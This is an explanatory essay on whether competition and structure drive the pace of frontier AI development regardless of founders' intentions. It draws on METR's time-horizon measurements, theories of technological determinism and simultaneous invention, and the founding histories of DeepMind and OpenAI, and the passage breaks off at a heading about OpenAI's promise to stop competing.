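# Whether AI development accelerates regardless of what its builders intend

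## The companies at the frontier and how fast AI is advancing

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A small number of companies train models at or near it. People who regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity founded or now lead several of these companies, and critics charge that this made the danger arrive sooner. The charge is connected to a more general claim that competition, money and selection set the pace of AI, so no founder, company or employee can change it by acting or abstaining.

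In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), Derek Thompson recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly urged a global pause in AI development, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has expressed support for slowing down. In July 2026 Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", along with OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. The more than 1,000 signatories saw "a real risk" that development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Most of them then continued building more powerful models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned from Anthropic too, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's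 research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed in his role.

Thompson imagines a later species studying these people and concluding that they suffered from the belief that they had no choice. That belief may be accurate or a convenient excuse, and their behaviour looks the same from outside in either case.

### The main frontier companies

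Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The company makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

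Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and can draw on Google's profits and in-house chips. Facebook's owner, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, also train large models. The best-known developers in China are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). All three publish the weights of many of their models, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them.

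### What goes into a new model

Progress at all of these companies depends on computing power, algorithms, skilled people and money. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic a company can do to train and run models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the methods that turn this arithmetic into ability, and better methods need less of it to get the same result. Gains in compute and algorithms multiply, so a company with four times the compute it had a year ago and methods three times as efficient can train as if it had twelve times the compute and last year's methods. Skilled people find better methods and keep enormous training runs from failing. Money pays for the people, the chips and the electricity. AI systems now also do a growing part of the research.

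Of these inputs, chips are easier to keep from a rival than ideas, because only one company can use a chip at a time. An idea can spread through a published paper or a researcher who changes employers, as Coxon did. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge alone can speed up a rival, though a company protecting ordinary trade secrets might say something similar.

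A model then passes through several stages, and a company can hold back at any of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. A pretraining run can take months and use a large share of the company's chips, and the company can postpone it or make it smaller. Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. The company can leave out certain kinds of task, or stop the run if the model shows a dangerous skill.

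After that, the company's own staff start using the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. A company exercising restraint at this point would keep the model out of research for a time. Customers get the model last, and the company can delay the release, limit it to chosen users or never release the model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents had changed researchers' daily work, but that people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

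A company can truthfully say it held back whether it withholds a finished model or postpones pretraining, but the effects are very different. Withholding a finished model from the public gives up revenue and denies rivals a close look at the product, but the company's own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Postponing pretraining delays the next model itself. The gap between internal and public models is also large enough to affect how progress looks from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the rate of progress has not changed, apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the chart includes its internal models.

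### Two senses of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean that a capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have, or that the rate of progress is rising. Arguments about AI companies often shift from one meaning to the other.

Take an imaginary AI system that can handle one-hour tasks today, and suppose that the length of task it can handle doubles every six months. Ten doublings bring it to 1,024 hours, about half a working year, and they take five years. Now let a new company make a discovery that doubles the starting length to two hours and changes nothing else. The system reaches 1,024 hours six months sooner, although progress runs at exactly the old rate from then on. (Steady doubling counts as a constant rate here, even though each doubling adds more hours than the one before.)

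Suppose instead that nobody makes the discovery, but after two and a half years the doubling time drops from six months to three. The remaining five doublings take fifteen months, so the system arrives after three years and nine months. The rate did rise in this case, but if it would have risen just as much without the new company, the company didn't make the system arrive any sooner.

Critics charge that the founders of the frontier companies made AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened had the founders stayed away. METR and others who measure "acceleration" mostly use the word to mean the rate of progress, not an earlier arrival date.

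### What METR measures

The most widely cited gauge of the rate is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

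p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log H − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t to complete, k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and H is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR at first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

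In March 2025, METR first estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, a pace of a little over threefold a year. It revised the estimate in January 2026 using more tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of tenfold a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

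| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days |
| January 2026, revised tasks | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2024 | 109 days |
| January 2026, revised tasks | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | public models, with new and harder tasks | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

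The rate of progress is about double the first estimate, though the November figure is slightly slower than the fastest January estimate. There is good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than they did before, but much weaker evidence that the rate was still rising during 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months. The original estimate was seven months, and four is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

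### How far to trust the numbers

The measured horizon depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement, because paying experts to spend days on them is slow and expensive. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. As a result, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) was imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November set extends that range, but most of its human times are also estimates, according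 to Faisal.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope of the trend. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have had more skilled people on the harder tasks.

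Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of thirty. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In METR's revised figures, the early GPT-4 models had horizons of under four minutes, near the start of this flat range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, beyond its end, so some of the fast growth between them was easier to achieve. That doesn't apply to growth since early 2025, which began above the flat range.

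A more serious limit is the kind of work METR can score. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. The November update added a few tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

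Records from inside the companies support a similar estimate of AI's current abilities, but it is harder to judge from them how fast those abilities are improving. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, far short of a working week. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

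In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared time horizons at an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam inferred the METR figures from scores on Epoch's index and had little or no data from Anthropic, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain. A 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on checkable software tasks well, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for research as a whole.

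### What a rising rate leaves open

Epoch AI found progress accelerating on three measures of capability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore works best. This suggests that a change in training methods caused the acceleration. But more spending on chips, a larger research workforce, fiercer competition or AI systems that speed up the research would also accelerate progress, and the trend alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

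METR's investigators saw internal data at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz summarised it. They thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), they had no decisive evidence of that, and much of what they saw allowed several plausible readings. Even with this access, they could not tell whether Anthropic's existence brought any capability forward, because that would require a comparison with a world without Anthropic.

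## What it means to say that AI development is driven by structure

People who say that competition, money and selection drive AI development may have any of four claims in mind:

- Somebody will build advanced AI eventually.
- The date of its arrival can vary only within narrow bounds.
- Competitors develop AI faster than they would if they chose a pace together.
- No single actor can change the date much.

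Many people believe all four claims and argue for them as if they were one, but some could be true without the others. Suppose a single world government did all AI research and intended to continue until it succeeded. Advanced AI would eventually arrive, but the government could delay it for decades by cutting the budget, and it would have no competitor to hurry it.

Suppose only two companies can build advanced AI, and both would like to go slowly, but each hurries because the other might get there first. They go faster than they would jointly choose. Yet either could greatly delay advanced AI by dropping out, since the other could then slow down, and if both lost interest, it might never arrive.

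When there are many developers, however, each one alone can barely change how long AI development takes, even though together they could change it greatly. Suppose a hundred equally productive teams, working at a pace that suits them all, would together take ten years to build advanced AI. If one team quits, the other 99 need 10/0.99 years, which is about five weeks longer. If half the teams quit, the work takes twenty years, and if they all quit, nobody finishes it.

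The claim that advanced AI will arrive on a nearly fixed date is the strongest on the list. If the date cannot move, then advanced AI is certain to come and no single actor can change when. A conditional version implies neither: if AI comes at all, it comes in the 2030s, but one powerful government could still prevent it. A fixed date doesn't require developers to race, however. If they are all waiting for the same kind of chip, they will finish at about the same time whether they compete or not.

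These differences matter for judging the people who run frontier companies. An executive's call for a global pause makes sense if the companies are racing and none of them can slow the field alone, but it would be pointless if nothing could change when AI arrives. Founders who say that others would have built AI anyway need only claim that no single actor changes the arrival date much. Critics who say the founders made AI arrive sooner must deny this, at least for those founders.

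### Technological determinism

Historians and philosophers have long debated similar claims under the name of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended part of this view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), arguing that every society that develops productive technology has to take the same path, in which the steam-mill follows the hand-mill and nuclear power follows electricity. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that nobody leaps far ahead (there were no experiments with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can roughly predict what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He thought the order was fixed because each stage depends on earlier ones. To build a useful steam engine, people had to understand steam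 and cast large iron cylinders accurately. Casting them required a metalworking industry, which required capital that earlier generations had slowly built up.

Heilbroner offered this as a plausible case, well short of proof, and he declined to put dates on the sequence. His own examples show that the timing can vary widely. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, many centuries before anyone used one to run a mill. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but the system took hold only in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. The argument gives some reason to think that AI had to come after certain chips and mathematics, but no reason to think that it had to come in this decade.

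Heilbroner also limited determinism to one period of history. Technical change seemed to people like an outside force once markets began to reward invention systematically, and while governments had few means of controlling the results. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this view, the drive behind technical change comes from institutions, so different institutions could weaken it.

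In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned with where technology ends up. According to his "technological completion conjecture", unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, neglecting a line of research would not prevent a capability in the long run, because progress elsewhere would open an indirect route or make the neglected research so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed. If that is right, a permanent ban on AI would have to become stricter over time, as smaller and smaller groups became able to build it.

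The conjecture could be false. A capability may be physically possible but too hard for any amount of effort to reach, or it may depend on a technology that nobody ever happens to develop. Research could also stop, and the conjecture doesn't cover that case. Bostrom defended eventual arrival but not a particular date. He accepted that funding decisions can bring a capability forward, and his account allows for an Industrial Revolution at a very different time, or none at all. He also thought the consequences of reaching every capability may depend on the order in which people develop them. Someone who accepts the conjecture can therefore still favor a delay if safety methods would arrive in the meantime.

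### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who in 2025 led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has tried to explain why societies struggle to decline a useful technology. He published a typology of determinist ideas in 2015 and discussed several in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. One is that people can pursue political goals through design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is that technology gains momentum, so people who have built a spread-out city around cars cannot easily go back to walking. A third is that inventions have unintended consequences, so history drifts. None of these ideas explains a long trend towards more powerful technology.

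Dafoe's own explanation is selection among competing groups. A group can live as it likes for a while, but it has to compete for the resources it needs to keep going. Military competition limits it further, because a group that prospers in peace can still lose a war. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

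Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, until Japan had lost the technology. That lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and said he would return with more ships. A 15-year revolution followed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, suggested that Japan had been able to refuse for so long only because the sea made it hard to invade.

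Japan made a real choice to abstain, and it lasted for generations, which counts against the view that the timing of technology can barely change. But the choice ended under outside pressure. This suggests that how long a country or company can abstain depends on how hard its rivals press. A frontier AI company has much less protection than an island, since its customers can switch to a competitor.

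Many historians of technology reject this kind of account. They study inventions close up, where they see people making decisions based on their ideas and interests, not technology acting as a force of its own. Dafoe thinks the disagreement is partly about scale, because scholars tend to find choice when they study particular decisions and patterns that nobody chose when they study centuries. He compares the historians to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, and dismiss a colleague who notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead.

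A mechanism that worked over centuries is hard to apply to an industry that changes in months, because selection in the literal sense needs time for some competitors to fail. Dafoe answers that people anticipate failure. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash, and much of the effect of military competition likewise comes from the fear of losing. This is plausible for AI too, but the pressure on a frontier company would then come largely from what its leaders believe their rivals will do and what they believe they would lose by coming second. Those beliefs can be wrong, in which case better information could reduce the pressure without any change in the technology.

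Dafoe also does not think that individuals are powerless. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because the ideas and character of the few people present matter a lot at pivotal moments in history.

### Simultaneous invention

The best-known evidence for determinism is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 such cases. According to Allport's summary in *Social Change* (1924), Ogburn thought that culture makes inventions inevitable by supplying the materials and concepts inventors need.

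Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people make or would have made, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog's account of his argument, one of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until others made them again. If several people can make a discovery independently, one person's genius can't explain it.

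This is good evidence that discoveries seldom depend on one particular inventor, but much weaker evidence about when they will happen. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Founders and investors have considerable influence over the second condition. A company that recruits hundreds of researchers to work on language models helps to meet it, and so may make the discovery happen sooner.

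The gap between one discoverer and the next also varies greatly. Merton included cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery someone else had made years earlier. Judging whether a founder made AI arrive sooner requires knowing how long the next person would have taken, which a count of multiple discoveries does not show.

Chance alone would also produce many multiples. If 1,000 inventors each hit at random on one of 1,000 possible inventions, the number of inventors per invention roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so the share of inventions with exactly k inventors is about e^(−1)/k!. About 368 inventions have no inventor, 368 have one and 264 have two or more. More than a third of the possible inventions therefore never happen, but a historian can list only the 632 that somebody made. About 42% of those are multiples, which might well make invention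 seem inevitable.

Coincidences in AI are even harder to interpret because the developers are not independent. Frontier companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so two similar models released in the same month may have a common source.

Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a better argument that a breakthrough is likely to fall within a narrow range of dates. The ideas behind training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody is likely to make whatever discoveries are possible. A breakthrough therefore cannot come before the computing power exists, and is unlikely to come long after that power has become cheap.

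But the window may not be narrow. Suppose the richest company can first afford the experiments for a certain breakthrough when they cost $100 million, and somebody is sure to make the breakthrough by the time they cost $10,000. The cost has to fall ten-thousandfold, which takes a little over 13 halvings. If the cost halves every six months, the window lasts less than seven years, and if it halves every two years, the window lasts nearly 27. A determined company could shift the date of the breakthrough by up to that length of time. Spending on chip development also affects how quickly computing gets cheaper, so the window can move.

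### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has published one of the most uncompromising recent defences of determinism. *The future of AI is already written*, by the company's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that people discover the sequence of technologies rather than choose it. Besides simultaneous invention, they cite the resemblance between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. They also cite the wheel as something that distant civilisations developed separately.

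Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI start-up, wrote a section-by-section reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025). He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Maya had no carts even though they had built a paved road more than sixty miles long. A determinist could answer that wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico. Drago replies that a theory which allows any amount of time can never be proved wrong, and that importing a technology is different from inventing it. Dafoe's account fits the case better than strict determinism does, because it allows for a society to pass over a useful technology until a better-equipped rival arrives.

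The essay has one piece of evidence about timing in AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022. That lag is short, but it might have been longer without OpenAI, which is one of the companies whose effect on the date is in dispute.

Their next premise is that societies cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They say the worldwide halt to human cloning proves little, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge. Drago objects that this premise is narrower than their opening claim that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites exist, and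 that nobody can test it if people judge a technology's importance by whether it got built. The objection about testing is weaker for AI, because Barnett and his co-founders have declared in advance that AI is decisive. If countries held it back indefinitely, that would count against them. But they also allow for delays of any length, so it is hard to say when they would be proved wrong.

Drago gives examples of people changing the order in which technologies mature. Subsidies, for instance, kept renewable energy going until it could compete with fossil fuels. His most relevant example is AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He concludes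 that such choices brought general AI decades closer.

The choices were real, but "decades" is a guess. Drago notes that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020, but this could equally be because the experts had overestimated the difficulty. If he is right that the choices sped up AI, by whatever amount, OpenAI's founders could have delayed it by doing something else in 2015. Closing OpenAI today would not necessarily regain that time, because its rivals now have the ideas and the investment boom that followed ChatGPT would not end.

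Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will win because machines can in principle do any task. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They also argue that a country that refuses such technology will fall behind. Drago thinks tools that assist people could remain competitive for a long time, because they would have more customers and their makers would therefore learn faster, though he admits he can't guarantee it. This part of the dispute is about what kind of AI people will build, and either side could be right even if the date isn't fixed.

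The essay ends by arguing that full automation is desirable, so people should hasten it. Full automation could be inevitable without being desirable, and some people who accept that it is inevitable deny that it is desirable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from another self-described technological determinist, objects that citizens may well have bad lives if their government no longer needs their labour.

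Barnett and colleagues argue that automation will eventually arrive, but their call to hasten it also undermines any claim that its date is fixed. They write that barriers "only delay the inevitable", and that the real choice is whether to speed up the revolution or wait for others to start it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. A company can sensibly recruit for something that would happen anyway, because it wants the profits, but this advertisement is for work that would make it happen sooner. A ten-year delay might be most of what people who think AI is dangerous want from a pause, and the essay doesn't show that such a delay is impossible.

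### How to tell a structural drive from fate

A structural drive is pressure towards speed that comes from the situation people are in. One way to look for it is to imagine replacing the heads of all the frontier companies with other competent, well-meaning people, while keeping the same owners, laws and supply of chips. If development continues at about the same pace once investors and rivals have had time to react, the drive is structural. If it slows a lot, the old leaders were responsible for much of the speed.

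The replacement leaders have to be people who could plausibly get the job and keep it. Leaders who immediately shut down their companies would slow AI development, but that would show only that a company needs someone willing to run it.

Another test would keep the original leaders and change the rules instead, for example by limiting the size of training runs at every company at once. If AI development slowed, its earlier pace was not inevitable, even if any one leader could have done little to change it.

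Something close to both experiments happened in Japan. The policy on firearms survived from one shogun to the next, but then a change in the country's situation overturned it within about 15 years. The case also shows that a stable situation can hold a technology back for a long time.

A determinist might answer that nobody is free to change the rules either, because countries compete as companies do. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, thinks this kind of argument treats humanity's capacity to act together as a constant. He grants that humanity isn't very coordinated, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose its path through the available technologies. This is more a hope about the future than evidence that countries can coordinate now. Dafoe's mechanism does apply to countries, and it implies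 that those that accept a limit will come under pressure to abandon it if others do not accept it. The strength of that pressure would depend on how quickly a country could gain by breaking the rule and how soon the others would notice.

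## What became of the companies founded to make AI safe

Critics of the founders often conclude that intentions seem to matter very little in AI development, because even people with good intentions, wealthy backers and a free choice of legal structure ended up pushing the frontier forward.

But a company can grow very fast without making AI arrive sooner. The founders' plans also differed, as did the step at which each company might have sped up AI development.

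### DeepMind and the sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he worried about it long before most of the field took the idea seriously. Hassabis imagined that as AGI came near, developers would stop improving their systems and study them closely with the help of the world's best mathematicians. Outsiders have guessed that the plan was also to bring the best researchers together under careful leaders before a rival could form, since a company with no close competitor could take its time checking its work.

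In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, after a bidding war that included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Hassabis kept the company in London and could pursue more or less what he liked. He knew when he sold that the race would be won by whoever could afford to stay in it, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, cited in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Two years after the sale, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind had rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from another Google research group for the project. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated the number at 5,000 in a 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published.

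The sale almost certainly let DeepMind move faster than it could have alone. Its effect on the field is less clear, because Google already had another AI group, Google Brain, which by Sutskever's estimate had about 100,000 of the same chips. DeepMind also spent years under no pressure to add to Google's profits, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing models until ChatGPT became popular. After that, in Mallaby's words, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

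DeepMind's hurry came largely from OpenAI. But OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind's sale to Google, because its founders were afraid of what Google would do with DeepMind. When OpenAI was recruiting its first researchers, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all "massive counteroffers" to kill the project, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. A plan to gather all the talent in one place works only if outsiders trust the owner, and they didn't trust Google.

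Hassabis's defence is that he would still like to follow his original plan but can't do it alone. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other major company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration near the threshold of AGI (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In June he told an audience at Stanford that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and he called for regulation quick enough to keep up (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This is consistent with the original plan, but that plan relied on a lead DeepMind no longer has. The arrangements meant to keep its work under independent control also failed. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, another review of the biography, lists an outside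 panel for DeepMind's health work and the international body Hassabis hoped for among a series of failures.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once his close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. He gave much the same account in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The lawsuit also made public the founders' early emails, which *OpenAI Email Archives* collects.

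On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he proposed a board of five, including Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. By November Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

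These safeguards dealt with who would own the technology, who would profit from it and when to release it, but none limited how fast it could be developed. Altman's stated mission was to create the first general AI, and in February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency" because DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders worked out what being first would cost. A system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 needed far more computing power than they had expected. In June Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and in July he proposed going from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware and wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The non-profit had announced $1 billion in commitments but raised less than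 $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to the defence OpenAI (2024) published that March.

The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take investment, but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, refused, writing that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. In the same email, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. Musk left in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose investors could earn a limited return.

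Judging by the emails, OpenAI's founders planned from the start, in 2015, to beat Google. Two years later they discovered that this would take billions, and they changed OpenAI's structure to raise the money. Their ambition therefore came before the investors, who are commonly said to have corrupted a cautious charity. The investment made GPT-3 and ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT led Google and others to put far more into language models. This is the clearest case of a company founded for safety speeding up the whole field.

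OpenAI's main defence is that building AGI required far more money than it could attract as a non-profit. It also points out that Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" without dramatic action. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised it would stay a non-profit forever, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the change had betrayed the mission.

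Altman has another defence, which accepts that OpenAI brought AI forward. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* he wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon but develop gradually. Waiting would leave developers with a large stock of unused computing power, and progress could be explosive once they began to use it. Starting early would also give society time to adapt to each new system. But the stock of chips depends on demand for them. OpenAI's success persuaded companies to buy and make many more, so its early start may have added to the computing power it was meant to use up.

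### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

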